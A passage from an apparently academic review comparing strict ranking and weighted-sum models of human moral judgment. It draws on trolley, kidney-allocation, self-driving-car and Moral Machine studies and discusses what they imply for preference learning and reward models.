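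Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) found a change of this kind when they showed people the switch and footbridge cases together. Researchers often use the intention principle, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is a side effect, to explain why people object more to the push than to the switch. Participants who saw both cases together rejected that principle. They adopted either a utilitarian principle and acted in both cases, or a principle against harmful action and acted in neither. Someone who ranked "never intend a death" first would have given the same two answers whether they saw the cases together or separately.

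The result fits coherence theory, because two verdicts that seem fine separately can look inconsistent side by side, and people then revise the principle behind them. It would also fit a simple wish to appear consistent. Unless researchers measure in advance how strongly each consideration supports or opposes the others, the coherence theory is hard to refute, because they can adjust those strengths to match whatever verdict people reach.

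### Rules at low stakes, agreement at high stakes

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation of why people sometimes set rules aside. It argues that the ideal moral judgment is the one everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain rationally. Working out such an agreement takes time and effort, so people usually follow rules that give roughly the same answer. They reason more carefully when a better answer is worth the effort, which happens more often when the stakes are high.

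Wu, Ren and colleagues, in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested this with 200 people, who each read one of two stories in a low-stakes or a high-stakes version. In the first, a doctor faces a line of ten patients, and the patient at the front is not the sickest. Symptoms range from low to medium severity in one version and from medium to high in the other. In the second story, a stranger offers a man named Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbors' front doors blue. Participants rated both following and breaking the usual rule on a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable):

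| Action | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line first | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the neighbors' doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Strict ranking has trouble explaining judgments about the doctor's patients. Someone who ranks order of arrival first should favor the first patient in both versions, and someone who ranks severity first should favor the sickest in both. Treating small differences in severity as ties would not help, because the difference in severity between the first patient and the sickest was the same in both versions.

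However, these ratings are weak evidence that people switch from one method to another. A person who always weighs property rights against money would also be more willing to paint the doors for $5 million. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgments alone may not reveal which method someone used, and suggest testing people under time limits. Participants' answers about how much Hank should pay the neighbors are better evidence of reasoning about agreement. At high stakes, a distinct group of participants chose an even split of the money, as people often do when they bargain.

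In the first experiment in *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), 360 people judged whether it was acceptable for a man named Hank to damage a neighbor's property in ten ways, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house. Each participant read about only one incentive, either a sum between $100 and $1 million or a threat to kill Hank's son. Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the amount of damage, but about 60 percent of participants rejected all ten acts. Their answers are consistent with ranking the rule against interfering with other people's property above any payment, although some of them might have accepted a larger offer than the one they saw.

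In the next experiment, Hank was offered $1 million to paint the house of someone he had picked from the phone book. Of 163 participants, 42 percent said that he should refuse. Another 42 percent said that he should accept and share the money with the owner, and fewer than 2 percent wanted him to give it to charity. The share who favored refusing is good evidence that many people put this rule above money, at least in a story. The others allowed Hank to break the rule, but mostly on terms the owner might accept. In a third experiment, participants chose sharing more often if they read that the owner was a reasonable person who would probably agree.

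It is less clear that people use rules mainly to save effort. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. If people used rules only to avoid reasoning, more reasoning should have made them rely on rules less. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use, and that the processes may be less hierarchical than the theory proposes.

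### The same acts, asked about differently

Moral judgments can also change with the way a researcher asks the question, a difference that, unlike stakes or reasons, could not justify a different answer. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) tested this in six studies with 719 participants. The studies contrasted killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. Which act people judged morally worse depended on how they gave their answers.

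Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023) compared a direct killing that saved 100 people with an indirect one that saved five in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, an earlier presentation of this research. Participants who saw only one type of case rated the direct killing as less right, with an average of 0.13 against 1.32 for the indirect one. Participants who saw both together rated the direct killing only slightly higher, at 0.59 against 0.50, so the important result is that the clear preference for the indirect killing disappeared.

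Other participants did a matching task. They read about both killings with one of the numbers saved missing, and filled in a number that would make the two acts equally right. If someone says that killing directly to save 20 people is as right as killing indirectly to save five, it follows that killing directly to save 100 is better. Separate groups chose between the acts or rated each one:

| Comparison | Direct killing judged better by choosing or rating | Direct killing judged better by matching |
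|---|---|---|
| Choosing against matching | 60% | 92% |
| Rating against matching | 53% | 93% |
| Same students, about two weeks apart | 53% | 86% |

A strict ranking predicts the same answer in every column, and so does a weighted sum with fixed weights, so the reversals count equally against both. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct their moral judgments on the spot to suit the task.

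They also make it harder to estimate how many people rank strictly. In the choice task, participants preferred the indirect killing about 40 percent of the time, although it saved 95 fewer people. Someone who put a ban on direct violence first would give the same answer. This answer almost disappeared in the matching task. But that task requires an exchange rate, and a person who thinks no number could make the two acts equally right cannot answer it honestly. Some of the 92 percent may have written a number only because they had to.

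In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) found similar reversals in cases that don't involve killing. Across three studies, 500 participants judged pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. They prioritized effectiveness more when matching the treatments than when choosing between them or rating them.

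People also answer differently when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas and asked both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" about each. On average, students called sacrificing the victim acceptable 43 percent of the time but said they would do it 51 percent of the time. The gap reversed when the victim was a close relative, such as a parent or sibling, with students calling the sacrifice acceptable in 38 percent of cases and saying they would make it in 30 percent.

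This gap is weaker evidence against a fixed moral ranking than the reversals are. A student can consistently believe that a brother's life counts for no more than a stranger's and still be unable to sacrifice the brother. But the gap does mean that a ranking of what people think is right may not match what they say they would prioritize, and these students were only imagining their actions.

### Adding exceptions to the ranking

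Defenders of strict ranking could reply that the order never changes and that researchers have left rules off the list. A longer list might include a rule against cutting in line, with exceptions for a medical emergency or replacing a dropped spoon. It could rank these exceptions above the general rule, or use different rankings in different places, as some driving rulebooks do.

Awad and colleagues considered a simple version for the deli, in which people may cut in if they are not asking for the main service, which is buying something. They also recorded whether each customer had already waited. These two features sort the 12 customers into four groups:

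| Wants to buy something | Has already waited | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | wants another soda |
| No | Yes | dropped a spoon; wants more tap water |
| No | No | asks about a catering order; has come to repair the oven; used the last of the soap; found no toilet paper |
| Yes | No | is diabetic; has fasted for 24 hours; is married to someone at the counter; belongs to a family whose father is ordering; wants a sandwich |

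A rule that uses only these features must treat everyone in a group alike, so it can't let the diabetic go ahead but make the sandwich buyer wait. Participants often distinguished between the two, so the list needs at least one more exception.

Awad and colleagues also argue that a simple rule with exceptions would produce all-or-nothing answers, whereas approval came in degrees. This argument is weaker because approval across the group would still come in degrees if each person followed a strict rule but people disagreed about the exceptions. To test the theory, researchers would have to look at each person's answers separately.

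Twelve yes-or-no answers can form 4,096 different patterns. A list that uses only the two features in the table can produce at most 16 of them, one for each way of answering yes or no to the four groups, so any other pattern would contradict it. Adding features splits the groups further, and four yes-or-no features have 16 possible combinations, which could be enough to give each of the 12 customers a different one. If they do, and exceptions can combine features freely, the list can fit all 4,096 patterns and so predicts nothing about these customers. Similarly, Manzini and Mariotti's proof about lexicographic semiorders shows that a model that can add a new criterion for every option can fit any set of choices.

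The theory still makes predictions if the list is fixed in advance. A person should judge two cases alike if they match on every listed feature. If an exception has a threshold, such as a delay of less than a minute or an offer of more than $10,000, that person's answers should change only at the threshold. The way a question is asked should make no difference. Landy and colleagues' experiments contradict this last prediction, and adding exceptions would not help, because no plausible moral rule makes a killing worse when a researcher asks about it on its own. A defender of the theory could attribute this result to errors in applying the list, but would then have to say which way of asking reveals the true ranking.

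New cases are the other difficulty. Hardly anyone has a ready-made exception for a stranger who pays someone to paint another person's house, yet many of Levine and colleagues' participants responded sensibly to the size of the offer, the damage and the owner's likely attitude. Levine and colleagues also point out that rules are useful because they are general, and that a rule detailed enough to cover every unusual case would hardly ever apply again.

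A defender of strict ranking could cover all such cases with a single exception, "unless the people affected would agree". That keeps the list short and may be how many people think. But to decide whether the owner would agree, Hank has to weigh the money against the damage, and enough money can make up for more damage. The exception would therefore bring back the trade-offs that strict ranking is supposed to exclude, even though the list itself would still be strictly ranked.

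## Ranked and weighted models compared on real moral choices

If researchers can keep adding exceptions, a strict ranking will fit any set of judgments. A harder test is whether it predicts new choices better than a weighted sum does. Researchers have seldom run this test on moral choices. In two comparisons with other models, one about how a self-driving car should drive and one about who should get the last life jacket, rankings predicted choices about as well as the other models did. Most other studies assumed some kind of weighting from the start. In all these studies, real people made hypothetical choices.

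### How a car should drive

The Reasonable Crowd dataset, which Helou and colleagues published in 2021, covers 92 traffic scenarios. Each has several trajectories that a self-driving car could take, and raters compared the trajectories in pairs. In one pair, eight raters preferred the first trajectory and two the second. Chang and colleagues used these ratings to test the rulebook in their ScenicRules benchmark.

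They sorted 19 driving rules into seven groups and applied five of the groups to these data. From highest to lowest priority, the five groups protect road users from direct harm, keep the car on the right part of the road, promote safer and smoother traffic, make the car predictable to others, and guard against risks that might develop later. Chang and colleagues designed the rulebook without using the ratings. They then estimated which trajectory the raters collectively preferred in each pair, and counted how often each model agreed:

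| Model | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Ranked rulebook | 80.9% |
| Ranked rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 82.3% |

These figures have margins of error of about two percentage points, so no model clearly performed best. That is still a good result for the ranking, because logistic regression and the random forest, unlike the basic rulebook, learned from the ratings.

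The typical rater agreed with the collective preference about 84 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues think such differences between raters explain much of the rulebook's 20 percent error rate. But a good enough model could match the collective preference more often than a typical rater does, because individual quirks partly cancel out when preferences are combined.

Chang and colleagues then let the order of the groups vary from one scenario to the next. The group that protects people from direct harm always ranked first, while an algorithm swapped the other four until agreement stopped improving. Agreement rose to 85.1 percent when the algorithm could swap only neighboring groups, and to 86.0 percent when it could swap any two. Chang and colleagues concluded that people's priorities depend on context.

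The five-point gain is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and the algorithm starts from the default order and accepts only changes that improve agreement with the ratings it learns from, so that agreement can never fall. Chang and colleagues describe separate training and test data for the tuned thresholds, but not for the tuned rankings. Some of the gain is therefore probably overfitting, meaning that the rankings fit accidents of these ratings. Tuning each ranking on some of a scenario's trajectories and testing it on the others would show how much.

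In one scenario where the default order failed, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default order ranks keeping a safe distance above being predictable, so it favors changing lanes to get away from them. Most raters wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The tuned ranking for this scenario puts predictability first.

This case can also be fixed without changing the order. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rulebook could distinguish violations the car causes from violations others cause, as Censi and colleagues' rulebook already does for collisions. The raters may have put distance above predictability but followed a narrower distance rule, such as "do not drive too close to people." Their choice in this scenario is consistent with either a different order or a narrower rule.

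### How people explain kidney decisions

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants imagined they were helping a hospital committee write its rules. They compared three pairs of patients, who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and criminal record. Two of the pairs came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers over time. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

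Some explanations closely resembled a ranking. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close", which describes a lexicographic semiorder. Seven participants ignored small differences in features they cared about. Three considered whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent.

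When a choice was hard, eight participants gave a single feature as their reason, while four gave each patient points. But people who give a single reason have not always ranked the features. One of the eight weighed everything first and used time on the waiting list only to break the tie, because the pros and cons seemed to "cancel each other out". Another participant valued waiting time highly but would let someone with a year to live go ahead of someone less sick who had waited ten years.

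Participants who gave points didn't all count the same way. One counted three advantages for the first patient and two for the second, as in tallying, but then said that dependents and years of life should weigh more. The participant who had described a semiorder was also one of the four who gave points, so the same person can rank in one case and add up in another.

Keswani and colleagues also showed participants five descriptions of ways to decide. Many chose the one that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, although they could say only which weights were larger. Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. This is evidence of how people justify their choices, but they may not know how they reach those choices.

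### Models of kidney decisions

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model around the shortcuts that people described in those interviews. In this model, a person first edits each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", and then adds up the edited values:

score = h₁(dependents) + h₂(life gained) + h₃(drinks per day) + h₄(crimes)

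Each h is an editing rule that the model learns from the person's choices. The more one patient's score exceeds the other's, the more likely the person is to choose that patient. When Cousins and colleagues fitted the model to real people's choices, they also let one feature change how a person edits the others.

They used existing data from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants who had each answered more than 300 questions on average. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70 percent of that person's answers, and tested it on the rest. They also invented five decision-makers with known rules and had each of them make 1,000 choices. The average accuracies were:

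| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited features, added up | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, editing the features made almost no difference to accuracy but produced more detailed descriptions. For one participant, dependents and drinking mattered most, and having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one. Years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. The model predicted 78 percent of this person's choices, compared with 76 percent for logistic regression, which did not capture the last two patterns.

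Cousins and colleagues simulated five decision-makers, two of them strict rankers, but did not fit a strict ranking to any real person. One ranker always chose a patient with dependents over a patient without. If both or neither had dependents, it chose the patient who would gain more years of life, and if those were equal, the one who had waited longer. The model that edits and adds predicted both rankers better than logistic regression or the neural network did, so a model that adds can imitate a strict ranker.

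In the first study, even a plain weighted sum with steep weights could have reproduced the choices of a strict ranking, because each of the four features had only three levels. If the levels count as 0, 1 and 2, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 are steep enough. One level on the top feature is then worth 27 points, while the other three features together can add at most 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26. Logistic regression predicts 90 percent of people's choices in this study, but that is not evidence against ranking. The individual weights would be more informative, since a person with weights of, say, 4, 3, 2 and 1 is not a strict ranker.

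### The one pair in 28 that matters

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) analyzed choices between kidney patients that come closer to distinguishing the two models. The choices came from an earlier experiment in which 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy.

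The patients differ on three yes-or-no attributes, a case Hogarth and Karelaia analyzed, and only one of the 28 possible pairs can distinguish a strict ranking from decreasing weights. For someone who puts age first, that pair is a young heavy drinker who has had cancer and an old, healthy light drinker. A strict ranker must choose the young patient. As a group, participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but they could still favor an older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

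Dickerson and colleagues contrast this with several language models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 favored the younger patient regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always favored the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. The researchers compare this to lexicographic ordering and describe human preferences as more nuanced.

That is a fair description of the group, but it may not describe anyone in it. In a hypothetical group of 100 strict rankers, 45 put age first, 30 put drinking first and age second, and 25 put health first and age second. If two patients are equally healthy and the younger one drinks more, 70 of the 100 choose the younger. If they drink the same amount and only the younger one has had cancer, 75 choose the younger. But if the younger patient both drinks more and has had cancer, 55 choose the older. The group's choices look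 as if people were adding up the two disadvantages, although each person is only following a ranking. Because all 289 participants judged every pair, researchers could check each person's answers to rule this out.

In a related experiment, participants could choose to flip a coin, and they used this option across many scenarios. People with a complete strict ranking should need a coin only if the two patients tie on every rule. Some participants may have felt torn between considerations they could not rank, which would fit a partial order. Others may have thought a lottery was the fairest way to decide, and that can itself be a rule.

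### One life jacket

In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues (2022) fitted strict rankings to individuals. They asked 673 people online who should get the only life jacket on an imaginary plane about to crash. The passengers differed in age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of surviving without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance.

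Each participant ranked the passengers in 17 scenarios. Twelve scenarios had two passengers, four had three, and one had four, based on people aboard the *Titanic*. Ranking two passengers gives one pairwise preference, ranking three gives three, and ranking four gives six, so each participant supplied 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 preferences.

The lexicographic model describes each person by a ranking of the seven features and a preferred direction for each feature, such as saving the younger passenger. It groups each feature's values into a few levels. Age, for example, is divided into children, middle-aged and old, so two passengers of nearly the same age usually tie. Because the direction has to be consistent, the model cannot represent someone who would save the middle-aged first, then children, then the old.

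These rankings predicted individual choices about as accurately as more complex models, including neural networks, so a simple ranking can usefully summarize a person's choices. But matching a neural network is not very hard when a person has stated only 30 preferences, because the network has little data to train on. Seven features can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and each can point in either of two directions, which makes 645,120 possible rankings. With so many rankings and so few answers, several will often fit the same person equally well.

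The way passengers were selected probably also helped the ranked model. Mohsin and colleagues drew most of them at random from a pool of 5,000 computer-generated profiles, and did not select pairs on which ranking and weighing would give different answers. In Şimşek's datasets, the two methods agreed on most pairs. If they also agree on most pairs here, we cannot tell from most of the choices which method a person used.

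### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car has to hit one of two groups, which can include children, doctors, criminals and pets, and the visitor decides which group it should spare. The site has collected about 40 million decisions. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, modeled the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their main model gives each group a value:

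value of a group = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

In the first sum, lᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group and uᵢ is how much each one counts. In the second, fₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies to the group and 0 if not, and λₘ is the strength of that principle. One principle counts against a group if the car has to swerve to save it, and another counts against people crossing illegally. The higher a group's value compared with the other's, the more likely visitors are to save it.

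The second sum, which Agrawal and colleagues call deontological, gives each principle a finite strength rather than a rank, so enough lives can outweigh it.

With little data, this model predicted choices better than a neural network, but the network overtook it as the data grew. Agrawal and colleagues then closed much of the gap by adding principles that apply when the two groups differ along some dimension, such as age or sex. They added these to the simple sum over the characters as further weighted terms, not as strict priorities.

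Other models of these data also assume weighing. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) treats each dilemma as a trade-off between values on several abstract moral dimensions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) estimates separate parameters for each of 1.3 million visitors from 18.25 million choices, or about 14 choices per visitor. Since the dilemmas involve 20 types of character, 14 choices are too few to determine one person's weights, let alone to show whether that person uses weights at all. Pooling everyone's choices provides enough data, but then a group of people who each follow a ranking, with different priorities, can look as if they are weighing, as in the kidney example.

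### Choosing between moral foundations

All these dilemmas are about who should live. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia-McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports studies in which people chose directly between broader values. Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgments rest on at least five intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first study, 75 British students filled in a standard questionnaire about these concerns and made 160 quick choices between pairs of words or phrases. For example, they might have to say whether it is worse to be cruel or selfish, which sets care against loyalty.

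If all the students had followed the same strict ranking of the five foundations, they would have chosen the top one in every pair that included it, the second in 75 percent of its pairs, and so on down to none for the last. Instead, they chose care 70 percent of the time, fairness 57, loyalty 46, purity 39 and authority 37. Differences between students can explain some of why these percentages are closer together. But even when Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues used each student's own questionnaire answers, students chose the foundation they had rated higher only 64 percent of the time.

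This is a low figure for a strict ranking, though the questionnaire measures the ranking imperfectly. The phrases also vary within each foundation. Someone who thinks cruelty is usually worse than disloyalty can still judge a particular betrayal worse than a mildly unkind act. That answer is inconsistent with a strict ranking of foundations, but not with a strict ranking of more specific rules.

Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues also analyzed how long the choices took, using a model in which a person gathers evidence until it clearly favors one option. Evidence built up more slowly when a student had rated the two foundations similarly, which suggests that foundations have different strengths and not just places on a list. However, choices between foundations ranked close together can also be slow under a strict order. People take longer to say that 6 is greater than 5 than to say that 9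 is greater than 1, although they have no doubt about the order.

### Survey respondents who never trade

Environmental and health economists often ask people to choose between packages, such as conservation programs that differ in cost and in the number of species they save. Economists call respondents who always choose the package that is best on the same attribute non-traders. In 1995 Clive Spash and Nick Hanley reported that a significant proportion of respondents in a survey about biodiversity refused to trade biodiversity for other goods. In 2002 Anthony Scott described similar "dominant preferences" in a health care survey.

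Survey respondents who never trade one attribute for another look like strict rankers, but someone who weighs attributes can give the same answers if the range of options is narrow. Suppose a woman would pay up to $60 for each species saved. If the programs in a survey always differ by at least one species and never by more than $50, she will choose the program that saves more species every time. If the costs differed by $200, she would start choosing cheaper programs. Her answers to the original survey show only that a species is worth at least $50 to her.

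People may also stop making trade-offs to simplify a tedious task. A respondent who faces a dozen questions with six attributes each can save effort by looking at only one attribute. Kjartan Sælensminde discussed both explanations in a 2006 paper on lexicographic choices in surveys, along with the possibility that some people really do have lexicographic preferences. Someone who simplifies does follow a noncompensatory rule during the survey, but might drop it for a more important decision.

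The number of non-traders in a survey is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of strict rankers than to an estimate of it. The limit is rough because a strict ranker who misreads one question will look like a trader. In 2006, Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere cautioned health economists against deleting answers that seem irrational, because they may reflect valid preferences.

### What accuracy can show about reasoning

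Two models can predict people's choices equally well but differ in how they explain them. Chang and colleagues' rulebook originally used the car's future path to classify nearby vehicles as in front, to the left or to the right. When they used the direction the car was facing instead, agreement with the raters hardly changed (from 81.0 to 81.6 percent), and the rulebook's preferred trajectory changed in only 23 pairs. But the deciding rule changed 251 times. If the raters had reasons for their choices, the explanations from at least one version must often have been wrong, and we can't tell which version from the accuracy figures.

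A model can also predict well when its account of the reasoning is wrong. Cousins and colleagues wrote the rules for five simulated decision-makers, so they knew exactly how each one chose. None used a plain weighted sum of the features, but logistic regression, which assumes one, still predicted 85 percent of their choices.

Low accuracy also does not prove that a model is wrong. One of the simulated decision-makers gives each patient up to three points, then adds random noise to the difference in points. When one patient leads by a single point, the noise reverses the choice about 16 percent of the time, so even someone who knew the rule perfectly could predict only about 84 percent of those choices. Real people are inconsistent too, so a model should not be expected to predict every choice.

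Accuracy is more useful for showing that a model has left something out. Agrawal and colleagues used it this way, taking their neural network's accuracy as an estimate of how predictable people's choices are. In the data for one dilemma, more than 99 percent of 649 participants let four humans die to save a dog and three cats. The neural network and a simpler model both predicted the opposite, so the researchers suspected a quirk in the data rather than a flaw in the simpler model. Where the network did better than the simpler model, they looked for what the simpler model was missing, then ran new experiments to test three of the patterns they found.

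Average accuracy across all choices can also hide a large difference between the ranked and weighted models on the few choices where they disagree. If a ranking predicts those choices poorly, people are not choosing by that ranking, but even if it predicts them well, they may be adding up points with steep weights.

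## What this means for learning values from behaviour

Preference learning means inferring what a person values from the choices or comparisons they make. Developers use it to fit language models to human feedback, and researchers have proposed it for decisions such as who should get a kidney. The fitted model then makes or recommends choices in cases the person never judged. Mistaking someone who ranks moral rules for someone who weighs them against each other can therefore do harm in new cases, even if it hardly affects accuracy on the original questions.

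### How comparisons become a score

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score r, and assumes that a person chooses option A over option B with this probability:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50 percent for a gap of 0, 73 percent for a gap of 1, and 95 percent for a gap of 3. A program fits the model by searching for the scores that make the person's answers most probable.

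The score is often a weighted sum of features. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, describe kidney patients by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, and write the model as

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + β₈(A₈ − B₈)

Here A₁ is patient A's value on the first feature, and β₁ is the weight one participant puts on that feature. Because the weights are finite, the model sets a rate at which any two features with nonzero weights trade off against each other, which a strict ranking rules out.

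The model also assumes that inconsistent answers mean two options have similar scores, so someone who picks A in 73 of 100 trials must value A slightly more. But someone who ranks rules strictly may answer inconsistently because of inattention, in which case the inconsistency isn't evidence of how close the options are.

### Two people with the same answers

Suppose Ana ranks "do not lie" strictly above helping people, while Ben weighs the two and thinks one lie is as bad as leaving 50 people without help.

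| People a lie would help | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tells the truth | tells the truth |
| 10 | tells the truth | tells the truth |
| 100 | tells the truth | lies |

A program asks both people ten questions. In the first, a lie would help one person, in the second, two people, and so on up to ten. Both tell the truth every time, so their data are identical. For simplicity, suppose each person helped adds one point to an option's score and a lie subtracts w points. If a lie would help n people, the model's probability of a truthful answer is 1/(1 + e^−(w − n)).

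Raising w makes all ten answers more probable. On the hardest question, where n is 10, the probability of the truthful answer is 73 percent if w is 11 and over 99 percent if w is 15. A higher w always fits slightly better, so the weight keeps growing for as long as the program runs. This happens whenever a person's choices follow a ranking perfectly.

Programmers usually prevent this by penalizing large weights. A common penalty subtracts λw²/2 from the log probability of the answers, where the programmer picks λ. With λ = 0.01, the best-fitting w is about 12.5. With λ = 0.001, it is about 14.7, and another tenfold cut adds only about 2. Ana and Ben then both appear to have an exchange rate of 12 to 17 people per lie. The model fits all their answers but gives a probability of over 95 percent that they would lie to help 20 people, which neither would do. The estimate depends on the penalty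 and the largest benefit in the questions, and hardly at all on Ana or Ben.

Ana and Ben answer differently when asked about 100 people. Ben's answer shows that his exchange rate is between 10 and 100, and further questions can narrow it down. Ana's answer raises her estimated weight above 100, but the estimate is still only a little above the largest benefit anyone has asked her about. Her answers will always fit some finite exchange rate as well as they fit a strict ranking, as do the answers of non-traders in economic surveys.

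Real data also contain slips. Suppose Ana presses the wrong key 5 percent of the time. On questions where a lie would help almost nobody, a Bradley-Terry model would estimate the gap between honesty and lying as ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points. If it also estimates from other questions that each person helped adds 0.1 points to the value of lying, it predicts that Ana would be as likely as not to lie to help 29 people. Questions about larger numbers of people would reveal the error, because she would still choose the lie only 5 percent of the time. Including a separate probability of slips in the model would also help.

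### What a single score can express

Debreu's proof that no utility function can represent a strict ranking of two continuous quantities also applies to the score, or reward, in preference learning. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, add that k ranked rewards cannot represent a strict ranking of k + 1 such quantities. Rankings with tolerances can also be circular, as with the flood plans P, Q and R, and a single score cannot represent a circular ranking.

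These results matter less when there are finitely many possible scores, as in any dataset, because steep weights or a curve that levels off can then reproduce a strict ranking. A neural network can learn such a curve, but only if the data contain benefits large enough to show it levelling off.

Risk is harder to handle with a single score. Suppose breaking a rule subtracts W points and all lower-ranked considerations together can add at most B points. If W is greater than B, an agent that maximizes its expected score never chooses an action that is certain to break the rule. But it will accept a probability p of breaking the rule for a reward of more than pW points, which is possible whenever pW < B. With W = 1,000 and B = 10, it accepts any risk below 1 percent if the reward is large enough. A strict ranker in Hausner's theory accepts no risk. The single score may describe people better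 here, since most participants in the trolley experiments accepted small risks to save lives.

### Learning a ranking or a constraint

Hüyük and colleagues' method learns several rewards at once, along with their order. For each reward it also learns a tolerance ε, below which a difference hardly counts. The probability that A is clearly better than B on reward i is

1 / (1 + e^−α(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ))

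where α sets how consistent the person is. If neither option is clearly better on the first reward, the second decides, and so on. The result is a lexicographic semiorder with random errors.

They tested the method on simulated cancer treatment, in which the doctors' first aim was to keep the average white blood cell count above a safe level and their second was to shrink the tumor. After training on 1,000 comparisons, the ranked model predicted 92 percent of new ones, compared with 89 percent for a method that learns a single reward. This advantage is unsurprising because the simulated preferences came from a ranking. But the ranked model also did best when the preferences came from a single reward, though by a smaller margin. It includes the single-reward model as a special case, so even if it predicted a real person's choices well, that would not show that the person ranks their aims.

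Hüyük and colleagues then applied both methods to about 2.5 million comparisons from liver allocation in the United States. They considered need (how soon a patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days a transplant would add). In the single-reward model, one day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. The ranked model put need first, with a tolerance of about 65 days. When the difference in need was larger than that, the less urgent patient would almost never get the liver, even if they would benefit more.

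The learned priority on need matches the procedure, which offers each liver according to how sick the patients are and then lets doctors decline it and wait for a better match. The result is evidence about an institution's rules more than about anyone's moral judgment. The model's design did not force this result. The first reward could have mixed need with benefit, but the learned one gave benefit almost no weight. Testing how firm the priority is would require cases where the gap in need is slightly too large to count as a tie and the less sick patient would benefit far more.

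Other methods infer hard constraints from demonstrations, which are records of what a person did. Hüyük and colleagues mention one by Scobee and Sastry, which starts from a known goal and looks for constraints that explain the person's behavior. For example, if a driver who wants to arrive quickly never cuts across a park, the park may be off limits. Hüyük and colleagues treat a constraint as a special case of ranking, in which the constraint ranks above the goal. But as with Ana and Ben, the driver may avoid the park because the shortcut saves only two minutes, and might cross it to get a dying passenger to a hospital.

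The evidence on human judgment favors different methods for different people. Weights suit most participants in the trolley and war dilemmas, because their answers changed with the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. A ranking with a tolerance fits the kidney interviewee who considered dependents only when years of life were close. A constraint is the simplest description of the minority who refuse to kill however many lives it would save, at least within the range researchers have tested.

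A ranked model can copy threshold deontology by putting an extra reward at the top of its ranking, such as one that counts deaths beyond the first thousand. That would describe people who make exceptions for catastrophes, but not the many who would kill one person to save two.

### People with several priorities

Both kinds of model assume that people know what they prefer. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) instead assume that one person can have several priorities that all carry authority, with no settled way to resolve every conflict among them. Their model keeps the evidence for each option separate rather than subtracting the evidence for one from the evidence for the other.

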